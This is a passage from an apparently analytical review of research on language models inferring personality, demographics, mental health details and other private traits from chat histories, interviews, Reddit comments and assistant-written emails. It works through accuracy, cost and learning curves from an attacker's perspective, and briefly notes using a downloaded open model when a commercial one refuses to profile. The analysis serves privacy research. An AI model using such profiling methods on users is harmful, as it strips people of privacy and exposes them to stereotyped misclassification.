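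### Twenty guided conversations

The validation study *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, from the University of Tartu, took direct questioning further. Each participant had 20 short conversations with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, four for each of five traits. One opening question for extraversion was whether the participant would rather spend time alone or call a friend after an exhausting day. The model asked follow-up questions until it judged it had enough information or the participant had sent ten messages. A separate model then read all 20 transcripts and scored the five traits.

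The scores correlated with a 50-statement questionnaire at 0.58 for extraversion, 0.46 for openness, 0.44 for neuroticism, 0.42 for conscientiousness and 0.38 for agreeableness. The average is 0.46, almost the same as for the assessing chatbot at Columbia. The longer procedure doesn't seem to have produced much higher correlations, but the study is too small to be sure. The researchers hoped for 100 participants and got 33, so the true correlation for agreeableness could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64.

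The Tartu researchers also report that the two methods gave "statistically equivalent" scores for conscientiousness, openness and neuroticism. The evidence for this is weak. They found no significant difference between the average scores from the conversations and the questionnaire for these traits, but a test with 33 people can easily miss a real difference, as the researchers acknowledge for conscientiousness.

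Equal averages would also be weak evidence that the model had judged individuals correctly. If it swapped each shy person's score with a sociable person's, the average would stay the same, but every guess could be wrong. For extraversion, by contrast, the averages differed significantly between the two methods, yet the correlation was the highest of the five traits, because the model put people in roughly the right order but scored the group as a whole too high or too low.

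Participants rated both profiles equally accurate, at about 4 out of 5. These ratings matter to anyone who wants to sell personality profiles to the people they describe, but they are poor evidence that the profiles are right, because people readily recognise themselves in vague descriptions that would fit almost anyone. The participants were mostly young, educated and comfortable with technology. They also answered the questionnaire after the conversations, so 20 discussions of their habits may have influenced how they described themselves.

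### Interviews and guesses without labels

Zhu and colleagues tested whether asking people questions is enough to make their personality easy to infer. They used interviews with 555 American adults from studies of how people adjust to difficult or changing circumstances, such as stress at work or illness. A human interviewer followed a script about each person's daily activities, how they coped, and recent good and bad experiences. The transcripts averaged almost 3,000 words.

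Three language models, none trained on labelled interviews, predicted personality from the transcripts of the 518 people with complete questionnaire scores. The highest correlation was 0.25, which GPT-4.1 Mini reached for conscientiousness, and no model exceeded 0.15 for any other trait. The models did slightly better on one statement from the questionnaire, "tends to be lazy", with a correlation of 0.27. People sometimes say that they put things off, which makes laziness easier to detect than traits such as a trusting nature.

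Interviewers led these conversations by asking questions, so questioning alone can't explain the assessing chatbot's success. The subject of the questions probably matters more. The Columbia chatbot and the Tartu questions targeted the Big Five, while Zhu and colleagues' interviewers asked about events and emotions. A firefighter's account of a bad night may reveal more about the job than about the firefighter's personality.

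The researchers also had the models classify each person as low, moderate or high on each trait. The models were correct 14% to 42% of the time, depending on the model, the trait and the instructions. For extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness, even the best model was correct less than a third of the time, so picking a level at random would have been more accurate.

Conscientiousness had the highest correlation of any trait, but its best score for placing people in the right group was 21%, the lowest of all. The models placed far too many people in the high group, with an excess of nearly 300 for conscientiousness and agreeableness. If two people's true scores are 2 and 3 on a five-point scale and a model guesses 4 and 5, it ranks them correctly but wrongly places both in the high group.

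With a few hundred labelled users, an attacker could correct much of this. If people with a guess of 4 usually turned out to be moderate, the attacker could move the cut-offs. The ETH classifiers were trained on people whose levels were known, so they could have learned this kind of correction. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the lack of fine-tuning limited their models' performance.

The Columbia experiment contains a similar error in the opposite direction. GPT-4 rated people's extraversion about 1.2 points too low on a five-point scale, and their neuroticism about 1.6 points too low. This doesn't affect the correlations, but if the researchers had sorted users into three levels with fixed cut-offs, the same ratings would have looked much less accurate.

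Other possible causes of the weak interview results are harder to fix. When the researchers had a model repeat its ratings of 50 people three times, the ratings were very similar, so averaging more of them from the same model would have removed little of the error. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering didn't improve the correlations either. These models were also far larger than RoBERTa-base, so a bigger model doesn't guarantee better guesses without examples of how a trait appears in this kind of text.

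There may also be a mistake in the data. The paper describes one of the ten questionnaire statements as "has few artistic interests" in one place and "is full of energy" in another. If the researchers mixed up any of the labels, they would have scored some correct guesses as wrong.

To see how much text the models needed, Zhu and colleagues cut each transcript to its first 100 words or its first 1,000. Most correlations were below 0.06 with 100 words, but with 1,000 they rose to about 0.22 for agreeableness and conscientiousness. Using the full transcripts did not improve the correlations further, although the models did place somewhat more people at the right level for openness and neuroticism.

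More text helps most when it covers something new about the person, which could explain why this result seems to conflict with the ETH finding that longer histories help. The last 2,000 words of an interview continue the same few subjects, whereas another month of chatbot use may add conversations about a job application, a family argument and a holiday to plan.

The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell* announces a more favourable result, that widely available models can predict personality as accurately as a person's close friends and family, or better. Friends' ratings agree only moderately with people's own questionnaire answers, so a model could be as accurate as a friend and still often be wrong.

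### How far the scores can be compared

| Study | People | Who steers the conversation | Trained on labelled users? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cögendez and colleagues | 668 | The user, in ordinary ChatGPT use | Yes | Up to 61% accuracy with three levels |
| *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* | 566 | The user with the assistant; the chatbot in the other two versions | No | Average *r* of 0.117 to 0.443 |
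| *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* | 33 | The chatbot, with questions about each trait | No | *r* of 0.38 to 0.58 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 518 | A human interviewer, with questions about life events | No | *r* of at most 0.25 for any trait; 14% to 42% accuracy with three levels |

Correlations for extraversion can be converted to accuracies for comparison if we assume that extraversion scores follow a bell curve, that the researchers cut them into equal thirds, and that the attacker chooses the best cut-offs for its guesses. The Columbia assistant's average correlation of 0.09 would then give an accuracy of about 36%, and the assessing chatbot's 0.54 would give about 51%.

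The ETH result for extraversion in chats about relationships would be 48% if that study had also used equal thirds. This is much closer to the assessing chatbot's result than to the assistant's, even though nobody told ChatGPT to investigate the user. A likely reason is that people who discuss their relationships raise many of the subjects an assessing chatbot would ask about. Training on labelled users may also have helped. The comparison somewhat favours the ETH classifiers, because it compares one of their best topics with an average Columbia conversation.

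The questionnaires also differ in precision. If a questionnaire's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects the trait rather than noise, then

$$r_{\text{measured}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

Zhu and colleagues measured all five traits with a ten-statement questionnaire, and the Columbia researchers used one with 60 statements. If the reliabilities were 0.60 and 0.85, the assessing chatbot's 0.443 would have fallen to about 0.37 with the shorter one. That is still well above the 0.25 that Zhu and colleagues reached for their best trait, so the shorter questionnaire probably explains only a minor part of the gap.

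None of these studies had all the advantages a provider could have. The ETH researchers had long chat histories and labelled users but couldn't influence what ChatGPT asked. The Columbia and Tartu researchers controlled the questions but had short conversations and trained no classifier. A provider could have its chatbot ask a few well-chosen questions, read the answers alongside years of earlier chats, and train a classifier on as many users as it could persuade to fill in a questionnaire.

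## Studies in which a language model guesses age, sex, country and other facts

Age, sex and country are usually easier to guess than personality. Everyday requests contain many clues to them, and general-purpose language models have already learned what a lot of those clues mean. An attacker who uses such a model needs far fewer questionnaires than the 668 that the ETH Zurich researchers collected to train their personality classifiers.

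### Borrowing knowledge instead of collecting labels

Suppose an attacker wants to know which users work in nursing or care. A classifier has to learn from labelled users that people who write about lifting patients often work in these jobs. A language model can make the connection without labelled users because its training text included job adverts, forum posts and news stories about care work. The company that built the model paid for that training, and a small attacker can rent the model for a few cents per target or download an open one for free.

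Staab and colleagues tested how much labelled data a language model's existing knowledge can replace. They took census records of New York residents born outside the United States, hid one fact in each record, and had GPT-4 guess it from some of the other facts. They also trained classifiers on about 100,000 of these records to make the same guesses. GPT-4 was given no examples, but it was almost as accurate as the classifiers for sex, income and place of birth.

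In a 2018 competition, specialists trained classifiers on 3,000 Twitter users to tell women from men, and the best entry for English text was right 82.2% of the time. GPT-4, also working from text, was right about 90.2% of 1,900 users from the same collection without any training on them. The comparison is not exact because the two tests used different users, but GPT-4's lead of eight points looks large next to the 1.2 points that separated the top three entries in the competition.

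A small attacker who relies on a language model also repeats its mistakes. If the model associates fluent English with Americans, it will guess the wrong country for fluent speakers elsewhere, and an attacker without labelled users to check against may never notice.

### What the Reddit study measured

In their main experiment, from 2023, Staab and colleagues gave nine language models 5,814 comments that 520 Reddit users wrote between 2012 and early 2016. The models guessed eight attributes: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its top three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex. The smallest version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, was right 51% of the time, and the largest was right 66% of the time.

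GPT-4 was also far cheaper than human profilers. Two of the researchers had spent a total of 112 hours in one week reading the same comments, work that would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20. At those rates, profiling a million people would cost around $4.3 million with human readers and $40,000 with GPT-4. GPT-4's price fell soon afterwards.

The accuracy is harder to interpret than the cost because the researchers labelled the Reddit profiles themselves, without asking the users for their true age or income. They read each profile, wrote down what they could work out and rated how sure they were. They could use search engines for the harder cases and, unlike GPT-4, could see which forum each comment came from. They tested the models only on the 1,066 labels they had rated at least "quite certain".

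With 520 users and eight attributes, there were 4,160 facts to guess, but the labels cover only about a quarter of them. GPT-4 was right about roughly 911, or 22% of the total. It would surely have guessed some of the others correctly, but nobody knew the answers. The 85.5% is therefore GPT-4's accuracy on facts that a careful human reader could find in the comments, and it is weak evidence of how accurate GPT-4 would be for users whose comments contain no such clues.

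Two other choices also favoured visible traits. The researchers took comments only from 381 forums they thought likely to reveal an attribute, including many devoted to a particular city or US state. They also put about a quarter of the labels in the easiest class, where the writer has often stated the fact, for instance by mentioning a master's degree, so recognising it isn't really attribute inference.

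Labels of this kind can also hide errors. If a woman writes about car engines, and both the researcher and GPT-4 take her for a man, the study counts the guess as correct. The researchers had a second person label about a quarter of the dataset, and the two readers agreed on 222 of 246 labels. Their agreement rules out a lot of careless mistakes, but both readers could have made the same wrong assumption.

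One result depends less on how the researchers made the labels, because it compares GPT-4's scores on the same labels before and after a commercial Microsoft tool deleted places, names, ages, dates and numbers from the comments. GPT-4's accuracy for location fell from about 86% to 55%, which is still high for text without place names. Across the attributes the tool was supposed to protect, accuracy fell by 41 points for the easiest labels but by only 8 points for the hardest. Deleting explicit details does little to stop an attacker who relies on dialect and context.

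### A thousand donated ChatGPT histories

Zaman and Garimella had better labels, because their 1,057 volunteers reported their own age and country. Gender came from the records of Clickworker, the site for paid online tasks that recruited them. The volunteers donated their complete ChatGPT histories in February 2026. Of the volunteers, 456 were from India, 206 from Nigeria, 205 from Brazil and 190 from Pakistan.

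The researchers sanitised the histories before testing them:

1. They discarded ChatGPT's answers and kept only what the users had typed.
2. They had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, flag messages containing explicit statements about the user, such as their age or religion.
3. They deleted the flagged messages and dropped users with ten or fewer messages.

The model flagged 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages originally donated. Many of the flagged messages were about jobs or habits, so the filter seems to have removed much more than plain statements of age or religion.

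It is less clear how well the researchers removed clues to country. The paper's introduction describes software that deletes names of places and organisations, but according to the methods section, they used it only to count disclosures. The filter's instructions also don't mention place of residence. The filter still caught many messages about location, which made up about 11% of those it flagged, but any it missed could have revealed the country outright.

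The same Llama model then read each sanitised history and guessed the user's country, gender and age bracket. The researchers compared it with a classifier trained on the volunteers' word choices, writing style and topics:

| Trait | Weighted F1, always the commonest value | Weighted F1, trained classifier | Weighted F1, Llama | Accuracy, always the commonest value | Accuracy, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
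| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 43% | 81% |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 66% | 76% |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 40% | 52% |

The result for country is the most impressive, but part of the task was easy because Brazilians mostly write in Portuguese. The trained classifier was also a weak baseline. It scored 0.52, barely more than the 0.49 or so that a rule would score by answering "Brazil" for anyone writing in Portuguese and "India" for everyone else, if every Brazilian wrote in Portuguese. For age, Llama did only slightly better than the classifier, so its much broader knowledge seems to have added little.

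### What the first 5% of a history reveals

Zaman and Garimella ran their test on growing portions of each user's history, starting at 5%. An average user had several hundred messages left after filtering, so even 5% could be dozens of messages.

Giving Llama users' full histories instead of the first 5% raised its accuracy from 59% to 81% for country, from 43% to 52% for age and only from 73% to 76% for gender.

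The median of 5% for gender, mentioned at the start, makes gender seem to leak sooner than it does. It leaves out users whose gender the model never got right. It also counts a default guess as an early success, because a model that called everybody male from the first message would be correct and stable at 5% for every man. Given a quarter of each user's history, Llama correctly guessed the gender of roughly 90% of men but only about 46% of women.

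More text sometimes made the guesses worse. Llama guessed the country correctly for 94% of Brazilians when given a quarter of their history, but for only 81% when given all of it. Perhaps some of them used more English later. An attacker could ignore the later messages, so 94% is the better lower bound on an attacker's accuracy for Brazilians in this dataset.

### Larger models guess better

Before the main test, the researchers compared four open models on 100 randomly chosen guesses for each trait:

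| Model | Parameters | Country | Gender | Age bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 68% | 62% | 38% |
| Mistral Nemo | 12 billion | 72% | 66% | 41% |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 77% | 71% | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 83% | 76% | 51% |

With 100 guesses per cell, a gap of four or five points between neighbouring models could be due to chance. But the models rank in the same order for all three traits, and the largest scores 13 to 15 points higher than the smallest on each. The models come from three companies and differ in more than size, so size may not explain all of the improvement.

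Llama 3.3's accuracy on all 1,057 users was within two points of its accuracy in the small test for every trait, so picking it as the best of four models doesn't seem to have inflated its score.

The smallest model guessed gender with 62% accuracy, below the 66% that always guessing "male" would achieve across all the volunteers. But the larger models' results show that the sanitised histories did reveal gender.

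### Chat histories compared with searches and videos

For 212 of the Indian volunteers, the researchers also collected Google searches, YouTube searches and lists of watched videos. They had Llama guess six traits from each source separately, and report these weighted F1 scores:

| Trait | ChatGPT | YouTube searches | YouTube videos watched | Google searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age bracket | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
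| Education | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Vote in 2024 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Gender | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Religion | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Income | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.62 |

ChatGPT histories gave the best results for age, education and vote, and searches did for the other three traits. Religion was inferred well from YouTube searches because people looked for prayers and rituals by name.

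Some of these differences are tiny. Only 38 of the 212 people were women, and the gap for gender between ChatGPT and Google searches amounts to about three women whom the model identified from one source but not the other. Always guessing "male" would score about 0.74. The comparison still supports the conclusion that a chat history is roughly as revealing as a search history, and companies have used search histories to target ads for two decades. A company that runs both a chatbot and a search engine could combine the two histories, and might well guess more accurately than with either alone.

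### Stereotyped errors

Llama made more errors with some groups than with others. It misclassified 165 of the 360 women as men, but only 56 of the 697 men as women. It identified none of the 59 users aged 45 or over. It correctly identified the country of 95% of Indians, but only 75% of Nigerians and 53% of Pakistanis.

The researchers read 600 of the explanations that the model gave with its guesses and found four recurring assumptions: that people with technical interests are men, that technical skill is a sign of living in the West, that fluent English is a sign of living in the United States, and that people with modern interests are young. A model's explanation isn't always the real cause of its answer, but the errors fit these patterns. All four assumptions would probably lead the model to guess wrongly about a 50-year-old Pakistani woman who asks for help with Linux.

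When the model guessed the wrong country for Pakistani and Nigerian users, it often chose a Western one, but less often than the paper's introduction suggests. The introduction says the model misplaced roughly a quarter of Nigerians and half of Pakistanis in the United States or Britain. The model guessed the wrong country for 140 people from Pakistan and Nigeria, but it guessed the United States or Britain for only 113 people in the whole study. It also wrongly placed about 60 people in India, and quite a few of them may have been Pakistani.

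Never recognising anyone over 45 lowers accuracy by at most six points, because so few of the volunteers were that old, but it makes the model useless to an advertiser trying to reach older people. The wrong guesses of Western countries reduce accuracy more and would be easier to fix. Llama could output any country in the world, whereas an attacker who knew which four countries the users came from could rule out the United States immediately.

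When the model guessed Nigeria, it was right 99% of the time, and when it guessed Pakistan, 98%. An attacker using it to look for Pakistanis would miss almost half of them, but few of the people it identified as Pakistani would be from elsewhere.

Zaman and Garimella argue that, as a result, people who fit the model's assumptions lose their privacy, while people who don't are treated as someone they are not. A wrong guess can protect a user from an attacker who wants the truth, but it can harm an adult whom a company mistakes for a child, or an engineer who never sees job ads because a system has classed her as someone the ads aren't meant for.

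### Why the researchers claim no universal lower bound

Zaman and Garimella used the same model to filter the messages and to guess the traits. They argue that this gave the attacker no advantage over the filter, but they "do not claim a universal lower bound", since the strongest commercial models might recover more. They also say that such models might do worse, because these models sometimes refuse to profile people.

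The first reason is a little odd, because a measured accuracy is a lower bound on the best attacker's accuracy precisely when a stronger model might recover more. Refusals don't change this, since an attacker whose commercial model refuses can download Llama 3.3 and get the same results as the researchers.

They are still right to avoid the word "universal", since a lower bound on accuracy applies only to similar users and comparable text. The volunteers were younger, more technical and more fluent in English than most people in their countries. The results therefore give a lower bound for attackers who have these histories or similar ones, but not for an attacker guessing about Americans from one conversation each.

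### Conversations about mental health

Three studies from October 2026 examined more sensitive facts and newer products. All three relied mainly on invented users, so the researchers knew all the true answers, but the results are less certain to apply to real people.

*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) used 240 profiles from a US health survey. Claude was told to keep personal information private by default, and played each person in a conversation with a chatbot about feeling low. GPT-5.4 then read each conversation and guessed 21 facts about the person, ranging from age and occupation to diagnoses and counselling history, with up to three answers for each.

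The headline accuracy of 76.5% is for first guesses and covers only the facts GPT-5.4 tried to guess, about nine of the 21 per conversation. Out of all 21, it got 33% right with its first guess and 41% within three guesses. As with the Reddit labels, the accuracy is high partly because it excludes the hard questions. Abstaining can be a good strategy for an attacker, but a score that leaves out abstentions shouldn't be compared with Zaman and Garimella's, which counts every user.

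Three guesses per fact were enough to get at least one of six sensitive facts right in 239 of the 240 conversations, and all six in 45%. One of the six facts is the person's level of distress, which has only three possible values, so three guesses will almost always include the right one. When GPT-5.4 guessed the level, its first guess was right 65% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. A conversation about mental health is also fairly likely to reveal a mental health condition.

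Wang and colleagues checked whether the invented conversations were realistic by comparing them with transcripts of real counselling sessions. GPT-5.4 found evidence about a similar number of facts in both, an average of 9.03 in the invented conversations and 9.11 in the real ones. But it found evidence of how severe a person's depression was in 86% of the invented conversations and 27% of the real ones, and evidence of the person's sex in 25% of the invented conversations and 86% of the real ones. The study therefore probably exaggerates how much people reveal about their illness and understates how much they reveal about who they are. The real sessions were with human counsellors, though, and people may talk differently to a chatbot.

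Longer conversations revealed only slightly more about the user, and people in serious distress revealed no more than people who were coping well. If the finding about length holds for real users, keeping a conversation about their mental health short would do little to protect them.

### What an assistant gives away in its emails

An AI assistant that answers emails for its user can reveal facts that the user never mentioned to the recipient. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave five assistants the stored memories of invented users, including records that pointed to one sensitive fact such as diabetes, pregnancy, Judaism or debt. Each assistant replied to a routine message about a hotel, a flight or a dinner. Another language model read only the reply and guessed the user's private traits.

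The researchers used only combinations in which the assistant could complete the task without the sensitive records. They also repeated each test with those records removed and subtracted the rate at which the guesser still named the trait. This is a strong baseline because it removes guesses that don't depend on the records.

Among the assistants told not to overshare, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each named the sensitive trait in fewer than 1% of cases, but the guesser's first guess still identified it in 21.0%, 14.6% and 13.0% of cases, respectively. An assistant might reveal a trait without naming it by asking for a low-sodium meal for someone with high blood pressure, or a fridge for medication for someone with diabetes. Muse Spark 1.3 did worst, naming the trait in 14.7% of cases, while the guesser identified it in 33.4%.

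A case counted as a leak if any one of five replies gave the trait away, so the rate for a single email would be lower. The researchers counted a trait as named, rather than implied, only if the reply contained a word from a fixed list. This favoured the assistants, because "keep kosher" isn't on the list for Judaism, though most readers would say the phrase states the fact or comes very close. Even so, Huang and colleagues show that a recipient with no chat history and no labelled users can sometimes learn a sensitive fact from one polite email.

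Removing the name of the trait from the assistant's memory barely reduced leaks. GPT-6.1 Sol leaked the trait in 20.6% of cases when the memory listed, for example, insulin and glucose monitors without the word "diabetes", compared with 21.0% when the records were unchanged. This suggests that users get little protection from simply never typing the name of their illness.

### Assistants with memory, and a direct test of the floor

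The third study looked at what builds up in an assistant's memory over many conversations. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, created 300 simulated users from US census records, each with 24 attributes such as age, occupation, health insurance and citizenship. Every user had 80 conversations with an assistant, which wrote a summary after each one. The assistant could read its earlier summaries during the conversation in only half of the runs.

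At the end, the model behind each assistant read all the summaries and guessed the 24 attributes. Average accuracy across four assistants was 59.3% when the assistant had used its memory and 53.3% when it hadn't. This measure gives less weight to attributes that overlap, such as personal and household income. Users had stated many of the 24 attributes themselves, so the figures measure everything the summaries reveal, not only what a model could infer.

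The researchers traced the six-point gap to a feedback loop. For example, a user mentions changing shifts, and the assistant records it. In a later conversation, the assistant offers advice suited to a shift worker, and the user says yes and adds a detail, which goes into the next summary. When the researchers removed such references from the assistant's replies, users later disclosed less. The drop was about twice as large as predicted from the effect on single replies.

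A user can't easily break the loop, because correcting a wrong assumption means stating the truth. Refusing to discuss a subject also revealed information. Simulated users refused more often when the true answer was sensitive, such as having no health insurance, and the model's next guess shifted towards that answer. Telling the assistant not to state or assume personal attributes worked much better, lowering the score to about its level without memory while keeping most of the improvement in answer quality.

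A small test with eight real people supports this finding. Each person had 30 conversations about matters in their own life and was told not to state any of eight attributes directly. The assistant's memory was on for half of the conversations and off for the rest. By the end, the model was right about 34 of the 64 attributes, and for every participant it had first guessed more of them correctly with the memory on than with it off. For seven of the eight people, the model correctly guessed at least one attribute that they didn't remember stating. Eight people are too few to say how large the effect is, but it is reassuring that the results from real conversations were similar to those from simulated ones.

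Kaneko and colleagues then did something that few studies in this area have done. They took the finished summaries and had two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3, guess the same attributes from the same text, with the same instructions and the same lists of possible answers. These are the scores for the runs with memory:

| Assistant that wrote the summaries | Guesses by the assistant's own model | Guesses by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Guesses by Kimi K3 |
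|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 56% | 64% | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 70% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56% | 64% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 60% | 67% | 66% |
| Average | 59.3% | 66.3% | 64.8% |

Both models beat the original score by four to eight points on every set of summaries. A researcher who had stopped at 59.3% would have reported a valid lower bound, but another attacker could have exceeded it by seven points with the same text and no labelled users.

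The two stronger models could reason at length before answering, while the assistants' own models could not, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of a better model from that of longer reasoning. This hardly matters for estimating the minimum accuracy an attacker could achieve, because an attacker can have both. The gain is also fairly modest. Gemini and Kimi scored within two points of each other, which might mean that they were near the limit of what can be inferred from the summaries, or only that two similar models miss similar clues.

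## How accuracy changes with more data

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3 made better guesses than weaker models from the same summaries, so an attacker can gain accuracy without new data. Researchers can also keep the method fixed and vary how many labelled users it learns from, or how much text it reads from each target. The most informative experiments on the number of labelled users used Facebook posts rather than chatbot conversations. Accuracy rose quickly over the first few hundred users and much more slowly after that, which makes it hard to estimate from results on 668 ChatGPT users how accurate OpenAI could be with millions.

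### The shape of a learning curve

A learning curve shows how a classifier's error falls as the number of labelled users, $n$, grows. Researchers usually describe it with the formula

$$\text{error}(n) = c + a\,n^{-b}$$

Here $c$ is the floor, the error that would remain with unlimited labelled users. The other term is the error that more users can remove. Its size depends on $a$, and how fast it shrinks depends on $b$, which is usually between 0 and 1. The floor applies to one kind of model and one kind of text, so it may be well above the Bayes error.

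*Learning Curves for Drug Response Prediction in Cancer Cell Lines* (2020) describes three stages as the training set grows. With very little data, a model does hardly better than guessing. It then improves steadily, and finally levels off as its error approaches the lowest achievable value.

To halve the removable error, an attacker needs four times as many labelled users if $b$ is 0.5, and sixteen times as many if $b$ is 0.25. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) points out that $b$ tends to be small in problems with many dimensions, so doubling the data reduces this error only slightly. Guessing traits from text has many dimensions because any of thousands of words could be a cue.

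The same paper shows why some curves flatten early and others keep improving slowly. Suppose an attacker learns each cue the first time it sees it. If there are $K$ equally common cues, the share still unknown after $D$ examples is about $e^{-D/K}$, which soon becomes negligible. If a few cues are common and most are rare, as with words, the unknown share shrinks as a power of $D$, and the attacker keeps finding new cues for a very long time.

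Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013), in *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media*, counted the words and phrases that men and women used at significantly different rates on Facebook. They found none with 50 users, 7 with 500, 1,489 with 5,000, and 13,152 with 50,000. Accuracy grows much more slowly than this count, because a difference that takes 50,000 users to detect is usually small.

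The power law describes many learning curves well, but not all. In one set of experiments covered by a review, *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), an exponential curve fit best in 64 of 86 cases and the power law in only 13. An exponential curve levels off much sooner, so the estimated gain from a provider's millions of users can depend on which formula is used.

A curve that fits existing data well may not predict accuracy with more data. *Logistic regression models for patient-level prediction based on massive observational data* (2020) fitted power laws to the performance of medical prediction models with tiny errors, but concluded that more research was needed before using such curves to predict performance beyond the data.

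### Why two points are not enough

Ganesan, Matero and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical Evaluation of Pre-trained Transformers for Human-Level NLP*, used posts from about 71,000 Facebook users who had each written at least 1,000 words, given their age and gender, and taken a personality questionnaire. The researchers averaged RoBERTa's internal representations of each user's posts into 768 numbers, compressed these to 128, and trained a simple linear model to predict a trait from them. They repeated the training on ten random samples of each training-set size and tested every model on the same 5,000 other users.

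With 100 labelled users, the correlation was 0.189 for extraversion and 0.248 for openness. With 500, it was 0.346 and 0.384. (The researchers corrected these figures upwards to allow for measurement noise. The uncorrected ones are about 27% lower.)

The simplest forecast is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each fivefold increase in users adds the same amount to the correlation. The correlation for extraversion rose by 0.157 between 100 and 500 users, so the line reaches 0.50 at 2,500 users and 0.64 at 10,000. At a million users it reaches 1.09, but a correlation can't exceed 1. The gains must therefore shrink at some point before then, and two data points aren't enough to show when.

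The usual formula does bend, but it has three unknowns, and two measurements can't determine them. For correlations, the formula becomes a ceiling minus $a\,n^{-b}$. For any plausible value of $b$, there is a curve that passes exactly through both extraversion results:

| Assumed curve | 2,500 users | 10,000 users | 1 million users | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b$ = 1 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
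| $b$ = 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| $b$ = 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Straight line | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.09 | None |

A researcher with 500 users could therefore conclude that a million more would add almost nothing, or that they would nearly double the correlation.

### What happened with 10,000 users

Ganesan and colleagues went up to 10,000 labelled users. They published the results for larger samples only as graphs, with the comment that performance "starts to plateau" for most traits. Soni, Matero and colleagues (2022), in *Human Language Modeling*, give the method's scores at 10,000 users for openness and age, so it is possible to check the straight-line forecast for those two:

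| Trait | 100 users | 500 users | Straight-line forecast for 10,000 | Result with 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.248 | 0.384 | 0.64 | 0.511 |
| Age | 0.650 | 0.729 | 0.88 | 0.795 |

Going from 500 to 10,000 users improved both scores, but only by about half as much as the straight line predicted. Since both fell so far short, there is no reason to expect that extraversion would have followed the line to 0.64.

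Three results are just enough to determine the three unknowns. For openness, they give a $b$ of about 0.31 and a ceiling of about 0.59. Better models have already exceeded that ceiling, so it is not the limit of what a provider could achieve with unlimited labelled users. HaRT, a model by Soni and colleagues, reads a person's messages in order and keeps a running summary of the writer. Trained on up to about 60,000 labelled users, it reached 0.619 for openness. An earlier model by Lynn and colleagues, which gives some messages more weight than others, reached 0.626.

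Much of that gain came from the model rather than the extra users. When Soni and colleagues trained an ordinary GPT-2 model on the same labelled users, it scored 0.521, barely more than the older method had scored with 10,000 users. GPT-2 may be a slightly unfair comparison, since Ganesan and colleagues found it weaker than RoBERTa with 500 users. But HaRT was built from GPT-2, so the gap of almost 0.10 between them shows how much a better way of processing the same users' posts can raise the score.

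### What this means for a study of 668 users

Researchers with 668 labelled users can plot a learning curve by training on 100, 200, 400 and then 600 of them. That would be worth doing, but all the points would lie on the steep early part of the curve, where forecasts that level off at very different accuracies look alike. Random variation between samples would make the forecasts even harder to tell apart.

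The Facebook results at least suggest a plausible size for the gain. On the fitted curve for openness, the corrected correlation rises from about 0.40 with 668 users to 0.59 with unlimited users. If an attacker has to sort people into three equal groups, the uncorrected correlations correspond to accuracies of about 42% and 47%, against a baseline of 33%, under the same assumptions as in the earlier conversion of the Columbia results. With Lynn and colleagues' model, the accuracy would be about 48%. Even with these gains, the attacker would put more than half of people in the wrong group.

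The ETH Zurich classifiers might gain more than this from more data, because the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa. Ganesan and colleagues compared fine-tuning with leaving RoBERTa unchanged and training a small model on its output. With 500 users, the F1 for gender was 0.60 with fine-tuning and 0.74 without it. For age, the correlations were 0.64 with fine-tuning and 0.66 without it. An extensive search for better settings didn't help.

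The comparison covered only age and gender, used at most 20 messages per person, and adjusted only RoBERTa's top two layers. It still suggests that someone could improve on the ETH results with the same 668 people. A provider with far more labelled users might also benefit from fine-tuning.

Text from unlabelled users helped much less. Ganesan and colleagues used posts from 56,000 users without labels to learn how to compress the 768 numbers. When they used only 500 users for this step, the extraversion score with 500 labelled users fell from 0.346 to 0.344. Unlabelled text may be more useful for training the language model itself, but a provider can't assume that its billions of unlabelled conversations will make up for a shortage of questionnaires.

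### How questionnaires limit the measured score

The corrected correlations in these studies can make an attacker look better than it is. The correction divides the observed correlation by a number that depends on the reliability of the two scores being compared, the guess and the questionnaire:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}}$$

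Ganesan and colleagues corrected their correlations using reliabilities of 0.70 and 0.77. The square root of the product of these reliabilities is about 0.734, so a corrected correlation of 0.346 corresponds to an observed correlation of about 0.25. The observed guesses therefore account for about 6% of the variation in questionnaire scores, whereas squaring the corrected correlation would give 12%.

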